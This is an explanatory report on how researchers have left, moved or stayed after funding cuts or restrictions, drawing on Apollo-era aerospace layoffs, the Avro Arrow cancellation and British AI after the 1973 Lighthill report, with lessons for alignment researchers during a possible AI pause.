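# What happened to researchers when their field lost its funding or was restricted, and what that suggests for alignment researchers in an AI pause

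## What counts as researcher flight and how it is measured

Researcher flight happens when specialists leave their field, their country or both after they lose funding for their work or a rule forbids it. Governments have caused it several times in the past sixty years, usually unintentionally. It matters for AI because alignment researchers might leave during a pause in frontier AI development (work on the most capable general AI models of the day) and still be gone when the pause ends.

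Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. An AI pause is an enforced or agreed halt to, or limit on, developing more capable frontier AI. AI researchers and executives debated such a pause in 2026. One common argument for a pause is that it would give alignment research time to catch up. That depends on researchers continuing to work on alignment during the pause. If many of them take other jobs and do not come back, the pause will help alignment research less than it appears to.

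Nobody has paused frontier AI yet, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Eight cases are documented well enough to be useful, and they fall into three groups according to what happened to the field. In the first group, funders withdrew money from a whole field but the work stayed legal. This happened to four groups of researchers: aerospace engineers as the Apollo Moon programme wound down around 1970, British AI researchers after the Lighthill report (a critical official review) of 1973, Soviet and Russian scientists after 1991, and US researchers in the federal cuts of 2025 and 2026. In the second group, a single project was cancelled but the rest of the field kept its budget, so people who lost their jobs might find similar work nearby. Physicists went through this in 1993, when the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction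 in Texas. Most of the nuclear weapons, submarine and rocket programmes that stopped also belong in this group. In the third group, rules restricted certain work. Biologists have lived under moratoria on recombinant DNA experiments, which join genes from different organisms, and on gain-of-function experiments, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. US stem-cell scientists worked from 2001 under a limit on what federal money could pay for.

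A funding shock is a sudden, large loss of money for a field or a single project. A research restriction is a rule that forbids certain research or bars certain money from paying for it. Researchers can sometimes replace lost money from another source, but that doesn't help against an outright ban. An AI pause would be a restriction, but it could also cause a funding shock for alignment researchers, even if their own work stayed legal, because many of them are paid by the companies that would have to stop.

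### What "half left" can mean

Suppose that a field in one country has 100 researchers when its main funder pulls out. The numbers here are invented. Two years later the same 100 people are doing the following:

| Situation after two years | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Same research, same institution | 50 |
| Same research, another institution in the country | 18 |
| Same research, abroad | 8 |
| Work at home that no longer uses the specialism | 17 |
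| No job | 7 |

A newspaper could correctly report that half of the researchers left, since 50 no longer work where they did, but only 8 emigrated. Relocation means continuing the same research in another institution, state or country, and it accounts for 26 of the 50 departures. Leaving the field means taking work that no longer uses the specialism, whether or not the person moves house. The country has lost 32 active specialists and the world has lost 24, or 17 if one assumes that the jobless will soon be back at work. Return means coming back to the country or to research. If 3 of the emigrants come home over the next three years and 5 of the people without research jobs find one, the country's number of active specialists rises from 68 to 76. A count that ended after two years would miss this increase.

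For alignment, the worldwide figure probably matters most. An alignment researcher who moves from San Francisco to London can still do alignment work, so the loss falls on one employer and perhaps one government. If the researcher joins a trading firm instead, everyone who wanted that work done loses out.

Some cases don't fit neatly into the table. Some people retire early. In a 2026 survey by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), 2% of respondents had retired or taken a buyout sooner than they intended, the same share as had lost a job. Others keep their job but change their research topic. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) treats such changes separately from leaving academia, and they could be a large part of the loss in a field like alignment. For example, someone who moves from alignment to product work at the same company has left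 the field.

Even the starting figure of 100 depends on who counts as a member of the field. In *Studying the brain drain*, an early test of tracking scientists through their publications, Laudel had to decide who belonged to a specialty before she could identify which of its members had emigrated. Alignment has no licence or professional register, so two honest counts of its members could differ a good deal.

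### Why people go, and what goes with them

What someone does after a shock depends heavily on the outside option, the best job that person could get if the present one ended. Economists treat a career move as a comparison of two expected values, each covering pay and everything else a person cares about in a job over the years ahead, as Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, explain in their review of earlier work. If one adds a cost of switching, *C*, the rule is that a researcher leaves when

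*V*(outside) − *C* > *V*(staying).

A funding shock lowers the value of staying for everyone in a laboratory at once, but the value of leaving varies from person to person. After the same dismissal, a good programmer can leave the field within a month, while an expert on a rare instrument may wait for the next grant because no employer outside the field needs that expertise.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully convey. An engineer who has watched hundreds of training runs go wrong may recognise a bad one within minutes without being able to explain how in writing. When that engineer leaves the field, the papers remain, but the skill goes out of use and a newcomer has to rebuild it through practice.

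Patent citations are indirect evidence of how much a researcher's presence matters. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied scientists who earned a doctorate in the United States and later emigrated. US patent owners made about 70% of the world's patent citations to papers these scientists published before leaving, and about 50% of those to papers they published afterwards. Papers can be read anywhere, so the drop suggests that local firms gain something from having a scientist nearby that they don't get from the papers alone. The measure is rough because a scientist who moves may also change topic or start working with local companies, and either would shift the citations.

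### Four ways of counting

The quickest method is to ask people what they plan to do. In March 2025, soon after the US government began cutting science funding, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed young biomedical scientists about their careers. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), they wrote to more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs, and 916 replied, about 7%. Of these, 93% said that six months earlier they had been likely to stay in the United States, and 72% said they were likely to stay at the time of the survey. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, and the 93% figure relies on respondents' memory. About a quarter of the respondents had also answered a question about satisfaction with their PhD before the end of 2024, and their recalled answers to it showed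 no sign of bias. That check does not cover the question about leaving the country.

A nationally representative sample helps with the first of these problems. CSTEPS's *SciOPS Survey on the Impact of U.S. Science Policy* used one and found 47% of academic scientists exploring retirement, but it cannot show how many of them will retire. Considering a move takes little effort, and researchers who want to leave may have nowhere to go. Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* compares the roughly 1,200 people who said in a *Nature* poll that they were considering leaving the United States with a pilot European recruitment scheme that has money for some hundreds of researchers from all countries combined.

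A few studies have checked stated plans against what people later did. *Expectations' predictive power regarding international return and onward migration of immigrants* (Özer, Remund and colleagues, 2025) matched a 2015 survey of 4,158 immigrants in the Netherlands to the population register. Within five years, 27% of those who had expected to return to their country of origin did so, against 4% of those who had expected to stay. *Explaining emigration intentions and behaviour in the Netherlands 2005-2010* (Van Dalen and Henkens, 2013) found that 34% of native-born Dutch people who intended to emigrate had gone after five years. Plans therefore help predict who will move, but they overstate how many people will. It is hard to say by how much, because in other studies that Özer and colleagues review, the share of intending leavers who left ranges from 10% in Sweden to more than 80% among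 newly arrived, highly skilled migrants who planned to go within two years. If the 28% of young US biomedical scientists who did not call themselves likely to stay in March 2025 are counted as intending leavers, those two rates give a forecast of about 3 to 22 departures per hundred scientists. None of the studies that compared plans with moves was about researchers facing a funding shock. Newly arrived professionals may be a closer match than the average immigrant, but that is a guess.

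The next method is to ask people later where they are. AIP does this every winter with new physics PhDs, and writes to the former adviser when a graduate does not reply. Mulvey (2026), in *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US*, reports that the share of non-US citizens living abroad after the degree rose from 16% for the class of 2023–24 to 29% for the class of 2024–25. This is much stronger evidence than a poll because it records actual moves, but it covers only one point in time, a few months after graduation, and AIP did not ask why people had gone. The usual weakness of follow-ups is that the people who left are the hardest to reach. Shvadron and colleagues point out that the US government's long-running survey of doctorate holders samples graduates abroad more thinly and gets fewer replies from them, which would tend to understate flight.

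Measures of researcher flight also differ in what they count. Ostertag (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, cites a survey in which 13% of 1,000 researchers with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, said that their labs had lost people to other countries because of funding changes. The 13% is the share of respondents who reported any such loss, and is not an emigration rate, though it is easy to read as one. A lab of thirty that lost one postdoc counts as much as a lab of five that lost four.

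Publications allow much larger counts. Nearly every paper lists its authors' addresses, so an analyst can follow a name from one country to the next. *The many faces of mobility* (Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2018) tracked nearly 16 million authors this way and found that 3.7% had affiliations in more than one country between 2008 and 2015. Almost three quarters of those kept an affiliation in their country of origin, so only about 1% of all authors gave theirs up. The count is probably too low. It misses anyone who moves and publishes nothing the following year. The software that decides whether two papers are by the same person also uses addresses as a clue, so it is more likely to mistake a researcher who moves for two people.

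People who stop publishing are a bigger problem for measurement. *International Scientific Migration and Collaboration Patterns Following a Bibliometrics Line of Investigation* (2012) acknowledges that publication databases contain little or no information about them, and recommends adding CVs. Shvadron and colleagues count only graduates with at least five papers, so their finding that 25% leave the United States within 15 years applies only to people who stayed in research long enough to publish that many. Kwiek and Szymula instead define leaving science as ceasing to publish, which counts teachers, managers and scientists at companies that keep their results private as having left. Some alignment work is also unpublished because companies keep it private, so the researchers doing it would be counted as having left even if they had not changed jobs.

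Return is also awkward to measure from papers. *Return migration of German-affiliated researchers* (Zhao, Aref and colleagues, 2021) treated the country that appeared most often on a researcher's papers in a given year as their main country for that year. It counted researchers as returnees if they began in Germany, had another main country for at least a year, and were back in Germany when the data ended in 2020. Those who left recently therefore had less time to qualify: two years for a scientist who left in 2018, compared with twenty for one who left in 2000.

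Payroll and tax records do not depend on researchers remembering past jobs, agreeing to take part in a study or continuing to publish. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked universities' records of grant spending to the earnings and tax records of their staff. These US records do not cover earnings abroad, so a person with no recorded earnings may be looking for work, raising a child or running a laboratory in Toronto. The paper therefore calls such people "nonemployed" rather than "unemployed", and it uses the 2020 census and publication data to tell some of these cases apart. Earnings records also show who pays a person and how much, but not what the person works on, so they would not show a switch from alignment to product work.

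### Why a comparison group matters

Even an accurate count of departures can mislead, because researchers leave in good times too. Kwiek and Szymula followed 142,776 scientists in 38 mostly rich countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten, without any particular shock. Many of them must have been students who never planned on a research career, and established staff surely turn over more slowly. Even so, if a third of a field's young authors had stopped publishing five years after a cancellation, that might be nothing unusual.

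Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. Say that 6% of a field's researchers left each year before a funding shock and 14% in the year after it. In a neighbouring field that kept its money the rate went from 5% to 8% over the same period, because companies were hiring scientists of every sort. The estimated effect of the shock is

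(14 − 6) − (8 − 5) = 5 percentage points.

Looking only at the affected field would have given 8 points, and comparing the two fields only after the shock would have given 6.

The calculation is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the comparison group. Its outcomes may start higher or lower than the first group's, but without the shock both groups would have had to change by the same amount. Similar trends in earlier years support that assumption but don't prove it. Tham and colleagues compare staff in labs whose NIH grant lapsed for more than 30 days with staff in similar labs whose funding continued, which is about as close a match as one could hope for. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* compares US scientists who collaborated with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013 with US scientists whose foreign collaborators in those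 years were from other countries. That is reasonable, but if Chinese universities began recruiting their former US collaborators harder around the time of the shock, the gap between the groups would widen even without added pressure in the US.

The comparison group must also be unaffected by the shock. If displaced researchers move into the neighbouring field used for comparison and push others out, departures rise there too, and the estimated effect of the shock is too small. Some shocks leave hardly anyone to compare with. When a state runs out of money, every field in the country suffers at once, and the nearest unaffected scientists work under a different government and for different salaries.

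## Aerospace engineers laid off as Apollo wound down around 1970

The American space workforce began to shrink about three years before the first Moon landing in 1969. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a NASA history, puts peak employment at 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 in NASA's centres and 10,000 in universities. By 1969, 190,000 of those jobs were gone. *American Space Programme Diminishes*, an April 1968 newspaper article, dates the peak to 1966 and reports a loss of 4,000 jobs a month.

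The industry's other customers cut back at the same time. Time magazine reported in October 1970 that military contract awards had fallen from a peak annual rate of $42.3 billion in 1968 to $34.4 billion in June 1970. Airlines bought fewer aircraft during the recession, and in 1971 Congress stopped funding the supersonic transport, a planned American rival to Concorde. An engineer who lost a job on Apollo therefore could not easily move to an aircraft or missile company, as aerospace engineers were used to doing.

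Layoffs explain only part of the fall. About 40,000 people lost jobs at NASA's contractors between June 1966 and June 1970, according to Battelle, a research organisation that surveyed the affected workers for NASA. *Aerospace Manpower Transfer to Small Business Enterprises* (Green, 1972), a later study that NASA also paid for, reports Battelle's figure. Most of the rest of the fall presumably came from workers who resigned, retired or moved to different work in the same firm.

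Kennedy Space Center in Brevard County, Florida, is the best documented local example. *Moonport*, NASA's history of the launch site, gives a peak of 26,000 workers in 1968. In April 1969 the centre's director, Kurt Debus, warned local leaders that a smaller budget would reduce the workforce from 23,500 to 18,500 by the end of June 1970. He hoped to manage much of this by not replacing people who left, since the contractors there were already losing 14% to 25% of their staff a year. The cut was deeper than he had warned, and by mid-1970 only 16,235 people worked there. Apollo launch operations had lost half of their 17,000 workers.

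Civil servants were much less likely to lose their jobs than contractors' employees. Civil service posts at Kennedy fell from 2,920 to 2,880 in the year to June 1970, and to 2,425 by the end of the programme. NASA had intended this difference. *Moonport* recounts that when members of Congress asked why the centre relied so heavily on contractors, its managers answered that hiring government employees for such a short build-up would have disrupted the civil service.

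Unemployment in Brevard County never went above 6.5%, although the county lost nearly 10,000 jobs, by a rough estimate about 15% of its total. The space programme had supplied more than 40% of the county's jobs, and if the centre's 26,000 workers made up that 40%, the county had about 65,000 jobs in all. Unemployment stayed well below 15% largely because people moved away. Contractors found many of them posts at other sites, and houses stood empty until retired people bought them. A local unemployment rate doesn't count people who have left, so it is a poor measure of how many specialists a place has lost.

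### How many engineers were out of work

National figures from the time differ by a factor of two. In the same article, Time put the number of unemployed engineers in May 1970 at 29,000, up from 4,000 in 1969. That December, *Unemployment of Scientists and Engineers* (Fischer and Offe, 1970) quoted a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had recently spoken of 60,000.

Four other sources give figures to compare with these two. *Engineering Unemployment*, in the radical magazine Science for the People, reprints a yearly series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics in order to attack it. *The present status of engineering employment* (Kinn, 1971) reports on a survey of engineering societies' members. *Reemployment Assistance for Engineers, Scientists, and Technicians* (1973), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the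 Labor Department's estimate for a wider group. *An Analysis of the Validity of Commercial Industry Employment Barriers* (Ware, 1973), a doctoral dissertation by a former aerospace engineer, gives a rate for aerospace engineers alone.

| Date | Group | Unemployed | Rate | Given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | 1.1 million engineers | 29,000 | 2.6% | Time |
| 1970 | Engineers, official series | 27,000 | 2.2% | Science for the People |
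| Late 1970 | 1 million engineers | 60,000 | 6% | Fischer and Offe |
| April 1971 | Aerospace and defence engineers, scientists and technicians | 75,000 to 100,000 | not given | GAO |
| Mid-1971 | Members of engineering societies | not given | 3.0% | Kinn |
| 1971 | Engineers, official series | about 34,000 | 2.9% | Science for the People |
| Late 1971 | Aerospace engineers only | not given | 5.3% | Ware |

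(The magazine prints 24,000 for 1971, but the 2.9% beside it only works with 34,000.)

The date explains part of the gap between 29,000 and 60,000. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, estimated that aerospace firms had laid off another 16,000 engineers and scientists between May and the autumn of 1970. Even if all 16,000 were engineers who had not found work, the total would be 45,000. The dean's figure may have been a rough guess, or he may have included people whom the official series left out. Fischer and Offe don't say how he arrived at it.

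The definition matters more for the largest figure in the table, because that figure includes technicians and scientists. Such estimates were also imprecise. Green attributes to the same department a figure of only 30,000 unemployed engineers, scientists and technicians nationwide for May 1971.

The official unemployment figures for engineers were probably too low. The 1971 figure came from a survey of professional society members, which would have missed engineers who stopped paying dues after losing their jobs. It also didn't count engineers as unemployed if they had taken whatever work they could find. Melvin Stevens, a 57-year-old engineer, found a job with a state highway department a year after his layoff, but he told Time, "Essentially I still consider myself unemployed." Most of the evidence fits a 1971 unemployment rate of around 3% for engineers nationally and about 5% for aerospace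 engineers.

### Where they went

The official series also suggests that many people left engineering. Between 1969 and 1971 the number of employed engineers fell by 57,000, from 1,220,000 to 1,163,000, while the number of unemployed engineers rose by only about 24,000. Some of the other 33,000 had retired, but many must have taken jobs that no longer counted as engineering. The true number who left was higher, because new graduates joining the profession offset some of the losses.

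Battelle's survey is more direct. Green reports that 33.4% of the workers it covered had found permanent jobs by the time of the survey, and gives the kinds of work they had found:

| New employer | Share of those permanently re-employed |
|---|---|
| Aerospace | 17.7% |
| Other manufacturing | 23.4% |
| Retail and services | 24.2% |
| Government | 9.0% |
| Other, including teaching and farming | 25.7% |

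About 6% of everyone surveyed was therefore back in permanent aerospace work. That is low, but many people had not had long to look, since Battelle published in May 1971 and more than 40% of the layoffs it studied had happened in the year to June 1970. Only about a third of those surveyed were professionals, and Green thought professionals had found new work less often than the rest.

Many laid-off engineers waited for aerospace work to return. Green's team interviewed 75 unemployed aerospace professionals in California, found mostly through personal contacts rather than random sampling. Many believed the government would soon start new programmes and need them again. Accomplishment was a bigger attraction than pay, named by 23 of the 29 who discussed why people chose aerospace careers. GAO also found that many engineers had put off looking for other work because they hoped to get their old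 jobs back. People who wait like this remain available to their field for a time, but the wait is very hard on them.

### Retraining and job-matching, 1971 to 1973

President Nixon authorised the Technology Mobilization and Reemployment Program in April 1971, with a budget of $42 million over two years. State employment offices were to find openings, pay up to $500 for a trip to an interview and up to $1,200 for a move, and arrange retraining. The Labor Department expected to find jobs for about 40,000 people and to give financial help to 30,000.

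By March 1973 the department was reporting that 50,424 people had registered and that it had helped 29,855 of them find jobs. GAO's auditors concluded that the jobs figure was too high, because local offices had claimed credit for people who had never registered and for others who had found work without the programme's help. The spending records, which are more reliable, show that only 10,365 people received financial help and that the offices spent $7.6 million of the $40 million set aside for it.

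One reason was that the offices looked for jobs where there were few. The Los Angeles unit contacted about 180 local employers, identified 316 openings and referred 1,025 people to them, of whom 26 got jobs. Seattle's unit tried using job lists from other cities, but none of its 246 referrals over two months led to a job. Engineers were also less willing to move than officials had expected. A private agency told GAO that about half of the engineers registered with it refused to relocate, and the programme paid for only 1,819 moves against a target of 10,000. In early data, most professionals who found work through the programme took a pay cut, averaging about $2,500 a year, from typical salaries of $10,000 to $15,000.

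Retraining worked best when a job was already available. GAO's auditors checked 60 people who had finished training with an employer and found 38 still employed. Classroom courses had weaker results. Of 20 people who had qualified to teach high-school mathematics, only two were doing so, although a large school district in the same county had 25 vacancies that the local office had not known about. A separate set of courses came from a study of which industries could use aerospace skills. By January 1973, 302 of the 329 students in these courses had found jobs, most in the field they had trained for. Neither GAO nor the department compared participants with similar engineers who had received no help, so it is impossible to tell how many would have found work anyway.

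All of this aimed to move people out of aerospace. None of the programme's money went to keeping specialists in practice until their field needed them again.

### What employers believed, and whether they were right

Engineers looking for commercial work were often told that they would leave as soon as aerospace recovered. Ware investigated how common this belief was and whether it was true. In late 1972 he sent questionnaires to engineers and scientists who had left aerospace firms in Huntsville, Cape Kennedy and Atlanta, mostly through layoffs, and received 389 replies, a response rate of 63%. He also heard from 175 of the largest companies in Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

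More than half of the companies, 95, were reluctant to hire people from aerospace. Only 30 cited the risk that these hires would return to aerospace, though 39% thought applicants would be easier to place if they could assure employers that they weren't just waiting for an aerospace job. Both employers and engineers worried more often about a lack of commercial experience, which 38% of the engineers listed as an obstacle.

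Companies' actual experience with former aerospace staff was fairly good. Of the 120 that answered a question about turnover, seven had seen unusually many of these recruits return to aerospace, 78 had not, and the rest were unsure. Among the 64 that felt able to compare, 55 rated the attitudes and work of former aerospace staff as equal to or better than those of other professionals. Of 191 engineers in non-aerospace jobs, 146 found the new job at least as satisfying as the old one, including 99 who found it much more satisfying.

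Ware concluded that people who had settled into commercial jobs were unlikely to return, but his best evidence does not fully support this. Aerospace employers had made real offers to 138 of his respondents, of whom 63 accepted and 75 refused. Even if only half of all such engineers would refuse, a sample this size would include at least 75 refusals about one time in six, so the result does not show that a majority would refuse. The 138 also included people who were still unemployed when the offer came, who were probably keener to accept. Employers therefore had some reason to fear losing a recruit to aerospace. Few companies had seen it happen, perhaps because there were still few aerospace jobs to go back to.

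Ware also asked people what they would do if an offer came. Of 325 who answered, 30 would accept without reservations, 153 would refuse, and 142 would accept on conditions, most often a guarantee of permanent work. When he combined real and hypothetical answers, about 60% of those under 35 refused, compared with 26% of those aged 50 or over. This matters for a young field such as alignment, because the people with the most working years ahead of them were the least willing to return.

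### The Space Shuttle and the next generation

NASA needed more people again once the Space Shuttle program was under way. Its contractor workforce grew by 47% between 1979 and 1988, according to *NASA Personnel*, a chapter of the agency's historical statistics. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the recruits were Apollo veterans. Ware's respondents were 41 on average in late 1972, so most were still of working age when the Shuttle first flew in 1981.

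*Protecting the space workforce*, an opinion piece in The Space Review, says that a good proportion of those laid off in the 1970s refused to return to the industry in the 1980s, and that companies recruited abroad to replace them. This is consistent with Ware's survey, but the article offers no data. It also attributes the Hubble Space Telescope's faulty mirror to a shortage of experienced staff, which is hard to establish from one failure. Some skills did go out of use, including part of the know-how behind the Saturn V's engines.

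Students reacted quickly to the layoffs. First-year enrolment in American engineering schools fell by roughly a quarter in the early 1970s and recovered around the middle of the decade. Since a degree takes about four years, the smallest classes graduated several years after the worst of the unemployment. Employers were already short of engineers in many fields by November 1972, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Ware cites. A funding shock can shrink a field twice, first when people leave and again years later when fewer students graduate.

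### California's layoffs in the early 1990s

The end of the Cold War brought a second large contraction. California had 376,200 aerospace jobs in 1988 and had lost more than 130,000 of them by February 1993. This time, researchers could use government records to follow individual workers who had lost their jobs. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry*, Paul Ong and Janette Lawrence of the University of California, Los Angeles, did so with unemployment-insurance and employment data.

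Two years after being laid off in 1989, half of the workers were jobless or had left California. About a third had found new jobs, earning 33% less on average. Only 17% had found aerospace work at close to their old wages. *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness*, in the newspaper's Orange County edition, gives that 17% for Los Angeles County alone, and 21% for Orange County. Of the engineers laid off in 1991 and 1992, 41% were out of work for at least 27 weeks. Thomas and Ong (2002), in *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers*, also found that the state's aerospace engineers were unemployed for a long time and earned less afterwards.

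These records cover only one state, so they miss anyone who took an aerospace job elsewhere, such as at Boeing in Seattle. This means at least 17% stayed in aerospace.

*Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* compared California's aerospace workers with workers from other durable-goods industries and found that the two groups had fared about the same. Much of the hardship may therefore have come from the state's weak economy rather than from anything specific to aerospace skills. The finding covers aerospace workers as a whole, so engineers with narrow specialties could still have done worse. The 1970s studies had no such comparison group, and they also took place during a slump.

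### The Avro Arrow engineers

Hardly any of this evidence concerns people who went abroad, but an earlier cancellation in Canada did send engineers to the United States, where some helped build Apollo. In February 1959 the Canadian government cancelled the Avro Arrow, a supersonic interceptor, and its manufacturer dismissed about 14,000 people almost at once. NASA was less than a year old and urgently needed engineers for Mercury, its first programme to put people in space. It hired about 30 from Avro. Jim Chamberlin, who had led the Arrow's technical design, became the first manager of the Gemini spacecraft project, and Owen Maynard worked on the Apollo lunar module.

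Thirty people are a tiny share of 14,000, most of whom were not design engineers, but they included some of the company's most capable designers. They could leave because a foreign employer wanted their exact skills just when they lost their jobs. American engineers had no such employer in 1970, because Western Europe's space programmes were small and the Soviet Union's was closed to them. Most of those who left aerospace took other work in the United States.

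## British AI researchers after the Lighthill report of 1973

British AI research in the early 1970s was tiny compared with the American space programme. Geoffrey Hinton, now famous for his work on neural networks, started his doctorate in 1972 at Edinburgh, the best-funded British centre. In an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), he recalled that about 40 researchers there shared one computer. Nobody surveyed these researchers when their funding fell, so the evidence about their careers comes from departmental histories and interviews that some of them gave decades later.

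Daniel Crevier gives the usual account in his 1993 history of AI. He writes that the mathematician James Lighthill called in 1973 for a virtual halt to British AI research, that leading groups such as Edinburgh's nearly fell apart, and that eminent researchers emigrated to the United States. People who were there confirm that the field shrank and jobs became very scarce, but their accounts contain much less evidence of emigration.

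### Why the Science Research Council wanted a report

Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who wanted to build intelligent robots, started a small research group at Edinburgh in 1963. Three years later it became a department, with a large grant from the Science Research Council (SRC), which funded research in British universities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist, came from Cambridge to join him. Both were more interested in using computers to understand the human mind, as Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024) explain in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*.

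The professors soon fell out. According to Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, they disagreed about what AI research was for and competed for time on the computer. Gregory had done much of the department's routine administration, and after he left for Bristol in 1970 his colleagues argued over who should take it on. The university gave each research group the status of a department and put a steering committee over them, but this didn't help. In Archives of IT's *Alan Bundy Full Interview Transcript* (2020), Alan Bundy, then a young research assistant, remembers the general meetings of those years as riotous.

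Jim Howe, who took over Gregory's group and later led AI at Edinburgh for almost twenty years, thinks these quarrels led to the report. He writes that the SRC had heard about them and asked Lighthill to review the field in response (Howe, 2007, *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*). Lighthill himself wrote that the council was receiving more and more applications for AI money, from so many disciplines that it needed an overall view (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). Edinburgh was also pressing for a DEC-10, the expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used.

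Lighthill was an outsider to AI, and the Science Research Council presented his opinion as independent. But the historian Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?*, a reinterpretation of the affair, that the council had given Lighthill a fairly strong indication of what it expected. The council may therefore have been losing confidence in AI before he wrote his report, and it might have cut the funding even without the report.

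### What Lighthill concluded

Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished in July 1972. He sorted AI by purpose. One category, advanced automation, meant using machines to replace people at particular tasks. He saw good progress there in reading printed characters, but found speech recognition and machine translation very disappointing. He also approved of using computers to model the brain and nervous system, which he considered a normal way to test theories in biology and psychology.

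Lighthill placed a "bridge" category, which he also called building robots, between automation and brain research. It covered devices that imitate human abilities without doing any useful job in a person's place. In his view, the main justification for this work was that it might help automation or brain research, but he thought it had done little for either.

This threatened the whole field, because Lighthill believed that only the bridge held it together. Without it, in his view, automation belonged with computer science and control engineering, and brain models belonged with psychology and neurobiology. He saw no reason to fund the two together or house them in one department.

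### The replies

The SRC published the report in 1973 with comments from four scientists, including the Edinburgh professors Michie and Longuet-Higgins. Michie passionately defended the department's work and asked for more money, especially for computers. Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. He regarded AI as a tool for studying the mind, and his reply coined the term "cognitive science" for such research. Lighthill had approved of this kind of research, and Hinton thought that gave Longuet-Higgins a way out. Hinton had also heard second-hand that the two men had been at school together.

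Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the work Lighthill dismissed had its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, thought "AI" was too vague a label for the council to have a policy for or against. So only two of the four defended AI as a field, and the two most senior AI figures at Edinburgh contradicted each other in print.

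John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, made much the same objection as Sutherland in his review of the report. He wrote that Lighthill had offered no argument for his categories and had ignored the possibility that AI had scientific problems of its own. Such problems would deserve study, he argued, even if the prospects justified only modest funding. McCarthy conceded that AI's practical contributions so far had little to do with its central ideas. AI researchers had developed the programming language Lisp for their own use and others had borrowed features from it, but someone could have invented those features without thinking about AI.

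In June 1973 McCarthy, Michie and Gregory debated with Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London for a BBC programme, which the University of Edinburgh's *Oral Histories* lists among its sources. According to Maize's *How to fail and be successful*, Lighthill's main scientific complaint was that AI researchers had oversimplified hard problems and failed to deal with the combinatorial explosion. If a program searches for a solution by trying sequences of steps, with ten choices at each step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps and ten billion of ten. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore be useless on a real one.

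Unlike most Edinburgh researchers of his day, Hinton thinks Lighthill was basically right about this. He says both sides assumed that computers would never become a million times faster, and that on that assumption the approach McCarthy favoured could not have worked.

### How an opinion became a funding cut

Lighthill advised the SRC but did not award its grants. Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, explains how such advice takes effect. As a civil servant, he had sat on a government research board, and he served on a jury during the same period. Both groups were full of sensible people who did not know what to think and were grateful to anyone with a firm opinion. Lam believes that most of those who judged AI proposals after 1973 had not read Lighthill's report but knew it was unfavourable. Its reputation did more harm than a literal reading would have justified. Without that reputation,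 Lam thinks, their decisions would have been somewhat random.

Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly, and Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, calls the reduction drastic, but neither gives a figure.

Work did not stop at once, even on robots. Freddy II, an Edinburgh robot that could pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble them into a toy, was in use until 1976. By 1977 David Warren and his colleagues had written a compiler for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The compiler ran on the type of American computer that Edinburgh had wanted.

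### Who left, who moved and who stayed

While the SRC was losing confidence in AI, Edinburgh was deciding what to do with its AI researchers. According to a rumour, a university committee planned to divide them among existing departments, much as Lighthill's reasoning implied. The research fellows and doctoral students wanted to stay together and sent the committee two petitions, which Bundy helped to organise. He believes the petitions changed the committee's mind. In 1974 it recommended a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a separate unit for Michie. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex and took several younger colleagues with him.

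Archives of IT has also interviewed Robert Kowalski, who did his doctorate at Edinburgh, in *Bob Kowalski* (2020), and Yorick Wilks, who worked at Essex, in *Yorick Wilks Full Interview Transcript* (2019). Together with the Edinburgh histories, these interviews make it possible to trace some of the better-known careers:

| Researcher and base in the 1970s | What happened next | Reason on record | Account |
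|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Edinburgh | Sussex, then San Diego, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon | Went to Sussex with his supervisor; none given for San Diego | University of Edinburgh |
| Christopher Longuet-Higgins, Edinburgh | Sussex in 1974, as a cognitive scientist | Probably bad relations with Michie | Bushell |
| Steve Isard, Edinburgh | Sussex | Went with Longuet-Higgins | University of Edinburgh |
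| Mark Steedman, Edinburgh | Sussex, then a post in psychology | Could not get an AI post | University of Edinburgh |
| Robert Kowalski, Edinburgh | Imperial College London in 1975 | A vacancy | Archives of IT |
| Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, Edinburgh | Edinburgh's computer science department in 1979 | Not documented | Howe |
| Donald Michie, Edinburgh | His own unit in 1974; co-founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1983 | University reorganisation; not documented for Glasgow | Williams and colleagues |
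| Stephen Salter, Edinburgh | Wave power | Not documented | Williams and colleagues |
| Alan Bundy, Edinburgh | Stayed | Got a lectureship | Archives of IT |
| Jim Howe, Edinburgh | Stayed, and led the department from 1977 | Already had a permanent post | Howe |
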